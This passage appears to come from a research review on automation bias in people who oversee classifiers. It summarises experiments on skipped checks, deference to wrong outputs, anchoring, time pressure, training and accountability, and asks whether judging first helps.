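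Manzey and colleagues compare the four cases to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at. They cite a flight simulator study in which pilots looked at their flight computer's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

However, the questions tested memory, which can change after a decision. A student who has just confirmed a diagnosis might infer from it what the nitrogen flow "must" have been. All but four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall everything they had checked, but a reading that exposes an error is easier to remember. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention more plausible, because students who missed the error spent no longer than usual on each reading.

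These shares are rough estimates because they are based on only 11 errors. The 95% confidence interval for skipped or incomplete checks is 23% to 83%, and knowing trust could account for as many as four in ten errors.

### What one failure changed

The same experiment tested how experience with the software affects trust and checking. Manzey and colleagues expected two feedback loops. When the software works, people trust it more and check it less. Skipping a check then usually does no harm, so they learn to skip more. When the software fails, they trust it less and check it more.

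Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and half did not. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The table shows how many followed it:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure reduced errors from nine in 44 to two in 44, a statistically significant difference. The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more common, but with groups of 22, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

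Students' trust in the software and their checking of it did not change together. Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, trust rose at first if the software had not yet failed. After an early failure, trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen an early failure did not check less as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. A manager who asks operators how much they trust a classifier may therefore learn little about how carefully they check it.

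### Skipped and shortened checks

An operator can have a sensible reason to skip a check. Suppose an airport scanner mislabels one bag in 50 and checking a label takes six seconds. An officer who checks every bag spends five minutes per error. If the scanner mislabels only one bag in 500, the officer spends 50 minutes per error. The more accurate the classifier, the less each check seems to achieve, although an error that gets through may be just as serious.

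The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. This fits skipped checks well, but it fits less well with students who made the effort to open every reading and still followed wrong outputs.

People can also start a check and stop too soon. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, participants saw only a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each image the participants had uncovered. Half of the bags used a suggestion arrangement, in which an aid that was right 85% of the time first displayed a green or red signal.

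When a bag contained no weapon, participants uncovered less of it with the aid than without. They could not know that the bag was harmless, and stopping early could also make them miss a knife when the aid wrongly displayed "no threat". The aid made that mistake only once in every 60 bags, too rarely to show how often participants would follow the wrong output.

Operators probably skip checks most often under a veto arrangement, because an output takes effect even if they never look at it. This is an inference, and it may not hold everywhere, because operators in Lorenz and colleagues' life-support study used the free time under a veto to check more. Under consent, operators are probably most tempted to skip checks when one quick press completes the whole job, as it did in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment.

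Operators seem especially likely to look at information without taking it in under consent, because they must respond to every case and checking may become habitual clicking. No experiment has compared how often this happens under each arrangement, and it is not confined to consent. In the first life-support experiment, 11 students opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. At least six of them must have worked under suggestion, because the consent group followed the wrong diagnosis only five times in all.

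### Trusting the machine over one's own judgement

Only one student in the life-support study knowingly followed a software diagnosis that the readings contradicted. But that contradiction was unmistakable, and operators often have weaker evidence. When they are unsure of their own judgement, they defer much more often and have better reason to.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They could not look at the photographs again, so a person who changed a correct answer had seen that the system's answer was different and chosen it over their own.

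The system was wrong 774 times, and in 138 of those cases (18%) participants abandoned a correct first answer. The rate was 33% when they had been guessing, 15% when they had thought their answer "probably" right, and 7% when they had felt sure.

Most of this deference was reasonable when the participants made it. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, while their own first answers were right 57% of the time when they guessed and 74% when they felt sure. Suppose the system's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. If the two disagree and the person is guessing, the odds that the system is right are

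(0.923 × 0.429) : (0.077 × 0.571), or about 9 to 1.

Even when the person feels sure, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the system. Participants' final answers were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the system, so they would have been more accurate overall if they had deferred more.

A sensible policy will therefore still produce some commission errors. A participant with only a vague memory of two faces could not have known which of the system's answers to reject. The life-support student had everything needed to reject the diagnosis, which makes that error a much clearer case of over-reliance.

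Operators probably follow outputs they suspect are wrong most often under a veto, because they can do so by doing nothing, whereas under suggestion they have to enter the category themselves. Nobody appears to have tested this inference either.

### How an output changes the evidence people need

A classifier's output is evidence, so an operator should need less evidence from the image to reach the same conclusion. In the earlier airport scanner example, 20 of 1,000 bags are dangerous, so the odds that a bag is dangerous are 1 to 49 before the scan. Among the bags that the scanner marks, the odds are 18 to 49, which is 18 times as high. An officer who takes this into account will search some marked bags that would have looked innocent without the mark.

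This becomes a bias if the officer gives the mark more weight than it deserves. The mark can also bias the officer by changing how they see the image. An officer who reads a hairdryer as a gun because the scanner marked the bag, and then treats the "gun" as confirmation, has counted the mark twice.

The threshold can change without affecting accuracy. Suppose two officers each judge 100 dangerous and 100 harmless bags, and both have a sensitivity (d′) of 2. The strict officer misses 24 dangerous bags and wrongly searches 10 harmless ones. The lenient officer misses 10 and wrongly searches 24. Both make 34 mistakes, but the strict officer lets through 14 more dangerous bags.

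Signal detection theory measures the threshold with a quantity called the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A criterion of zero favours neither answer. The strict officer has a criterion of about 0.3 and the lenient one about −0.3.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used this measure to compare ways of presenting AI help. In a puzzle full of misleading cues, 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from a language model that was right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation, and the third also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used a "hypothesis-driven" design, which helped them explore the evidence but recommended no answer.

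| Design | Criterion compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation with exploration tool | 0.21 lower |
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.34 lower |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | 0.09 lower (not statistically significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. People who saw recommendations had a lower threshold of evidence for saying that a theme was present, so they tended to find more real themes but also to report more that were absent. In the groups given a plain recommendation or an explanation, this threshold also fell from the ten training puzzles to the ten test puzzles. The hypothesis-driven design kept the threshold close to that of people working alone, but participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 with the plain recommendation.

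Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and recommend designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. Their concern makes sense for the forensic analysts in their opening example, whose false matches could lead to false accusations. But a stable standard is not always a good one. People working alone had a very strict criterion of about 1.16, so a somewhat lower one could be an improvement wherever a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

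The shift may also have a simpler cause. If the language model answered "present" more often than the participants would have, those who followed it would show a lower criterion even if they read the words as before. In Rieger and colleagues' baggage experiment, the aid erred towards raising alarms, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 bags. Participants' criterion fell from −0.10 without the aid to −0.20 with it, part of the way towards the aid's criterion of −0.56. A classifier that errs towards not raising alarms would presumably have the opposite effect and make operators miss more.

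Both experiments compared a suggestion with no suggestion. Consent and veto arrangements also present a category, so they should move the threshold too. A veto may move it furthest, because an officer who is unsure lets the output stand. Both points are inferences, since neither experiment included consent or veto.

### When wrong advice overturns a correct judgement

The most direct way to tell whether an output misleads someone is to record their judgement before and after they see it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen.

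The answers were percentages, which the researchers converted into a classification. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one common DNA sequencing method needs in a sample. If a laboratory overestimates this share, the genetic test may give a false negative and mislead the doctors who choose the treatment.

In 67 of the 560 judgements with AI, the expert switched to agree with the AI. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

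That figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was. The 560 judgements include many in which wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement, because the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake. The choice of denominator also makes a large difference in the face-matching experiment, where the 138 abandoned answers are only 1.4% of all trials but 18% of the trials in which the system was wrong.

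The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. They were off by about 12 percentage points with it and 14 without. But a better estimate changes the classification only if it crosses the 25% line, and when experts crossed the line to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Overall, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's, its weight fell to 0.30, so the experts partly recognised poor advice but did not disregard it.

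A weight of 0.30 can be enough to change a classification. Suppose a pathologist correctly places a sample below the line with an estimate of 20%, and the AI says 40%. For poor advice, the fitted model gives

final estimate = 2.2 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.30 × 40 = 27%.

The sample is now on the wrong side of the cutoff, even though the pathologist rejected most of the AI's correction. An operator can thus make a commission error by compromising with the machine, without deciding to trust it.

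Some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. People who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same number, and no group repeated the task without AI. This variation may also have affected the weights, because an unusually bad first estimate tends to improve on a second attempt regardless of the AI's output.

The experts worked under a suggestion arrangement, so they could settle on an estimate between their own and the system's. A consent screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse" would rule out that compromise. This might protect people from anchoring, or it might lead them to approve a wrong output in full. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements.

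### The effort of correcting a suggestion

Rejecting an output often takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects reviewers, using 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Half of the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

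People who had to type rejected fewer figures, accepting more of both the wrong ones and the correct ones. Beck and colleagues present this as reduced engagement, but the typing group was slightly more accurate (68% against 66%). After adjustment for differences between participants, the two groups were equally accurate, and the typing group still made fewer corrections.

The effort seems to have made people want more evidence before they objected. Whether that is good depends on the classifier. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so the reviewers had many errors to catch. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, needless changes would be a larger danger, and requiring a little effort might improve accuracy. Even then, the harm would outweigh the gain if the few missed errors were serious.

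Consent arrangements can make rejecting an output much more work than accepting it. In the life-support simulator, confirming a diagnosis took one press, while a student who refused had to manage the fault without that help. Under a veto arrangement, accepting takes no effort. Consent and veto arrangements should therefore discourage rejection more than a suggestion arrangement in which the operator has to enter a category either way. However, no experiment has varied the arrangement and the effort separately.

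Participants accepted some errors because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Someone who does not know the rule can check attentively, without trusting the machine too much, and still accept the error. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors participants accepted because of the suggestions.

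### Attitudes and first impressions

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week before the task. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall than sceptics, even though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance more strongly than demographic characteristics did.

Scepticism helps when more than half of the suggestions are wrong, but it may not help with a good classifier. Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which people who trusted automation more made better use of the system's help. Hiring sceptics to oversee a classifier that is nearly always right could produce more harmful reversals.

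Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This made no detectable difference to how people judged the next seven. This seems to conflict with the life-support experiment, in which one early failure led to more checking for the rest of the session. A likely explanation is that the students knew about the failure because the simulator's warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, whereas the reviewers apparently had to spot the early errors themselves. Reviewers who missed those errors would have had no reason to check more.

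A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect either. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best.

### What time pressure does

Pilots and drone operators made more mistakes when they were busy, as the earlier sections described. One might suppose that hurried people fall back on the machine. Three of the experiments above tested this, and the results are mixed:

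| Task | Time limits | Reliance on the machine | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells (Rosbach and colleagues) | 10 seconds or no limit | Higher under pressure | Equally often, but with larger errors |
| Faces (Hua and colleagues) | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to view | Higher under pressure | No significant difference |
| Bags (Rieger and colleagues) | 5 or 10 seconds to decide | No detectable difference | Not reported separately |

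In the pathology study, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases both with and without a time limit. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. This difference is only suggestive because the cases were few and varied widely. There is firmer evidence that the time limit increased anchoring. Under it, the weight given to the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance rose significantly.

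In the face-matching experiment, people changed their answer in 17.7% of trials when they had seen the photographs for two seconds, compared with 14.8% when they had seen them for ten. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried first answers were less accurate, so they differed from the system's output more often and people had more occasions to switch. Most of those switches were improvements, and the system's help raised accuracy most when people were most hurried. Each person saw only two wrong outputs at each time limit, so the experiment could have missed a real increase in accepted errors under time pressure.

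The baggage experiment suggests that time pressure can impair people's judgment even without an automated aid. With five seconds instead of ten, participants became much worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones (d′ fell from 2.81 to 1.96), whether or not they had the aid. Time pressure also made them require more evidence before calling a bag dangerous, whereas the aid made them require less. The aid was less accurate than participants were without it, so they had little reason to rely on it when rushed.

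When operators make more errors under time pressure, they may be judging the evidence less well rather than trusting the machine more. The two causes call for different responses, because a warning against over-reliance does not help an officer who had too little time to see a knife.

Rosbach and colleagues note that their countdown was unrealistic for pathology, where pressure comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a time limit on each one. A veto arrangement does set a time limit on each case. If their results carry over, a short veto window would shift operators' judgements towards the outputs they are supposed to question, but no experiment has yet tested this by varying the length of the window.

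## Do expertise, training and accountability reduce over-reliance?

Expertise, training and accountability can each reduce over-reliance, but none of them removes it. Practising with machine failures helps people with the kinds of failure they practised on. Holding operators accountable for their accuracy or overall performance seems to help, though this evidence is old and limited. Nearly all the experiments used suggestion arrangements and lasted a few hours at most.

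### Experienced radiologists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each radiologist saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

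| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. Even so, they got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that compared its radiologists only on cases the machine gets right would therefore see almost no benefit from experience.

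The table does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided, so part of each drop may come from losing a helpful suggestion rather than from being misled. With 27 people in three groups, the estimated differences between groups are also rough. There seems to be no direct replication, and the result is stronger evidence about how people respond to advice than about any screening product now in use.

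Other evidence on professionals is mixed. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also gave up correct judgements to agree with an AI. In the flight simulator study *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Years of work with dependable automation may teach people that they seldom need to look for problems it has not flagged. If so, experience with the task could reduce over-reliance while experience with the machine increases it.

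### Military cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check every identifying feature against a guide.

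| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in five practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between participants | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the better measure of over-reliance because it leaves out the rounds with correct advice. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

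The two groups also differed in skill. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two possible answers. A cadet who can recognise the tail has more reason to refuse advice than someone who is guessing. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation little support. Cadets knew more about AI, but people's background in AI did not predict their errors once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets or members of the public. The cadets were also mostly men, all attended one American institution, and took part in 2025, three years after the public.

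Cadets paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases. Both groups responded similarly to an AI and a human analyst. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not help in this experiment because the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other.

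A cadet who ignored all the advice would have lost little, since about half of it was wrong. With a good classifier, the same reluctance could be harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

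Cadets and the public reportedly rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably do not measure under-reliance, because they must include many rounds in which the person's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. Otherwise, since only about half of the advice was correct, people would have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The experiment therefore shows that cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but not whether the two groups made equally good use of correct advice.

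### Practising with a machine that fails

An organisation can let its existing operators see the machine fail instead of hiring better ones. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, excluding one for not following instructions. The students used a version of the life-support simulator described earlier that recommended repairs but left them to carry out the work.

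All the students were told that the software might fail and that they should check it. Half of them trained with software that missed two of ten faults. They recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done. The other half trained with software that worked perfectly.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The software missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

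| | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the software missed a fault, apparently because the students who had practised kept checking the system when nothing seemed wrong. The second time, the students who had only been warned did almost as well. Experiencing the first failure seems to have been more effective than the warning.

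Commission errors did not fall. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Before that, both groups had opened only about 60% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse experiment, run by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in 2006. Students who had been given wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms. This fits the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which one early wrong diagnosis made students less likely to follow a later one.

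With about 11 students per group, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect on commission errors, but the results of the two experiments are consistent. They suggest that airport officers trained only on harmless bags that the scanner marks as dangerous may learn to question its alarms but still let through a knife that it misses. Training should include both kinds of mistake, and officers need to find out afterwards what was in each bag.

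### Teaching people about automation bias

Explaining over-reliance to people takes fewer resources than simulating it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

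| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

The lesson reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the first group. The order to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Adding a second crew member did not help either, but the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch a screen.

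None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A person who remembers the lesson can check each instruction as it arrives, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an event the aid has missed. Practice with missed faults may reduce omissions more effectively because it builds a habit of looking without a prompt.

Even the students who had the lesson followed 43% of the wrong instructions, with accurate gauges in front of them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means eliminate, but training can still reduce the bias.

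### Accountability for accuracy

People are accountable when they expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes this from responsibility, which is an obligation to do something. An officer may be responsible for every bag on a shift but never have to explain a decision about any of them.

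The effect of accountability on over-reliance seems to depend on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied people in flight simulations. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on AI-assisted hiring, reports that automation bias fell in that study when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Other kinds of accountability may not help. For example, an officer who has to explain long queues has a reason to check fewer bags.

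In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, which closely resembles overseeing a classifier. Their aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. Accountable students may have followed the less reliable aid less readily. The experiment had only about 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability, so the result needs repeating.

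When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

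The researchers did not control who felt accountable, so careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots are also already responsible for the safety of their aircraft at work, so being held accountable by an experimenter may add little. Students have no such background, which could explain why accountability changed their behaviour more.

Skitka reports a related pattern among 39 students who used the automated aid in another experiment. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility made more omission and commission errors. But reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough to prevent such errors. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, participants who learned about the system's errors checked its output more, while those who were told about their own responsibility did not. An organisation that wants more checking would probably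 do better to review a sample of decisions and ask operators to explain them than to state in their job description that they are responsible.

### Drift towards fixed habits

Operators also train themselves as they work. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a simulated drone while looking for people in photographs. The students could see only one task at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" in each of 100 ten-second trials and was right in 80. Its "danger" signals were right 70% of the time and its "safe" signals 84%.

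Students could look at the photographs or follow the signal without checking it. Schuler and Yang counted how many students followed signals unchecked more than 90% of the time and how many did so less than 10% of the time.

| Trials | "Danger": over 90% | "Danger": under 10% | "Safe": over 90% | "Safe": under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 4 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| 26–50 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 51–75 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
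| 76–100 | 16 | 15 | 20 | 6 |

By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students followed either almost all or almost none of the "danger" signals without checking. The other ten fell in between. Students followed 54% of these signals unchecked on average, but that figure doesn't describe how most of them behaved.

Schuler and Yang describe the students as eventually following or discarding the aid. "Discarding" is partly misleading, because a student who looked at the photographs after every signal would also fall into the under-10% group. That group may therefore include the most conscientious checkers as well as students who ignored the aid. Its size did not change significantly, and the clear shift was towards following signals without checking them.

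This drift was not obviously a mistake. Scores for finding people stayed about the same, while steering scores rose from 156 to 202 points as students spent more time on steering. If the penalty for missing a person had been more than a few points, the same habits could have led to very poor results.

Experience can also make people less careful under consent arrangements. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen 50 or more permission prompts. But students in the life-support simulator checked more after they had seen the automation fail. What operators learn from experience depends on whether they find out about the machine's mistakes.

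### Why a single session can mislead

Behaviour changed considerably during the drone experiment's trials, which took only about 17 minutes, but an operator may use a classifier for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes through repeated use.

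They divide the overall effect of assistance into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect of assistance is the change in performance when someone first uses it. The habituation effect is the difference in performance between regular and first-time users. Suppose operators without a classifier misjudge 10% of a group of difficult cases, all of which the classifier gets wrong. With the classifier, new users misjudge 20% of these cases and regular users misjudge 50%. The immediate effect is 10 percentage points and the habituation effect is 30, so a study of new users would find only a quarter of the 40-point overall harm.

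The two parts can also have opposite signs. A classifier might mislead people at first and help them once they know its weaknesses. A trial that measured only the overall effect might find no effect, and the hospital would not learn that better training for new users could make the tool worthwhile.

Wang and Baiocchi add a "skilling effect", which compares people who lose assistance after regular use with people who never had it. If the operators in the example misjudged 15% of the difficult cases after losing the classifier, instead of the original 10%, using it would have reduced their own skill.

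Even a long trial can mislead if researchers switch assistance on and off at random from case to case for the same operator, as they often do. Earlier use of the classifier may already have changed how the operator decides without it, and the assisted decisions come from someone with less exposure to it than a regular user. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when people come to over-rely on a tool, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn how far to trust it. They would instead give some operators assistance throughout and others none, and have the rest start or stop at different times.

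Research on remedies has the same problem. Kahn and colleagues' participants classified only ten aircraft. Skitka's students flew shortly after their lesson, so the study did not test whether such a lesson still helps after a month of accurate outputs. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last either.

### Remedies under different arrangements

No experiment described here gave the same remedy to people working under different arrangements. The radiologists, the cadets, Bahner and colleagues' students and Skitka's students all worked under suggestion. Experience of failure is the only remedy with evidence from two arrangements, because the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment worked under consent. But that was a separate experiment with a different kind of failure, so we cannot tell from it whether the remedy works better under one arrangement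 than the other.

Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, and suggests that the effects of accountability may depend on the level of automation and the type of control. Accountability may have less effect under a veto than under consent, because an operator who overlooks a wrong output has taken no action and may not remember the case, while one who approves it has made a decision that a supervisor can ask about. Practice with unannounced failures should help more under a veto, because operators must notice errors without being asked to respond. Nobody appears to have tested either idea.

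## Does it help if the operator judges first, or sees only some cases?

If operators judge first, a wrong output can't influence their first answer, but much of the benefit can disappear once they see the output. Two other arrangements have done better in tests. One is to keep human and machine judgments separate and send disagreements to a second person. The other is to automate the cases in which the classifier is confident and give people the rest. Both can raise accuracy, but neither reliably catches mistakes a classifier makes with high confidence.

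An organisation can add these changes to its existing arrangements. Under suggestion or consent, the screen can hide the classifier's category until the operator has entered their own. Under a veto, requiring the operator to answer first would hold up every case until somebody responds. An airport can also mix the arrangements according to the classifier's confidence, using automation or a veto for clear-cut bags and having an officer decide on doubtful ones.

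### Judging before seeing the output

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a program that predicts which prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its risk rating, then confirm or change it, much as in a consent arrangement. They reportedly disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time.

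In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave a rating that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgment first.

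The table shows how many people were right in the third case, where the AI was wrong:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 49 of 74 (66%) | 28 of 76 (37%) |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 32 of 74 (43%) | 26 of 76 (34%) |

The first row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had, so it shows how strongly the rating influenced them. The second row better shows whether judging first improves decisions. Its difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.256), and the data are consistent with anything from about 7 percentage points fewer correct decisions to 25 points more.

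Only ten of the people who judged first adopted the AI's rating outright, while 32 settled on "medium", which counted as wrong because the statements pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. This resembles the anchoring among pathologists described earlier.

Hiding the AI's rating also deprived people of useful help. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of people who saw its rating judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who did not.

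In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements suggested innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's rating and 28 among people who had. Agudo and colleagues had removed the ambiguous statements, so the AI's wrong rating influenced people even when the evidence was clear.

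### The price of making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept an output, including requiring them to give their own answer first. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. Picking the ingredient is the part most like classification. A simulated AI identified the correct ingredient in 75% of the meals.

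In the "update" design, participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the "wait" design, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, and in the "on demand" design, it appeared only if the participant clicked a button. The researchers found no significant differences among these three designs, so they pooled them and compared them with two that displayed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The results below therefore don't isolate the effect of answering first.

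| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Three designs that encourage thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must also have made less use of correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

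Participants rated the three designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also reported slightly less trust in the AI and less desire to use the system, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between acceptance and effectiveness, partly because people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses an interface by user satisfaction could therefore end up with more commission errors.

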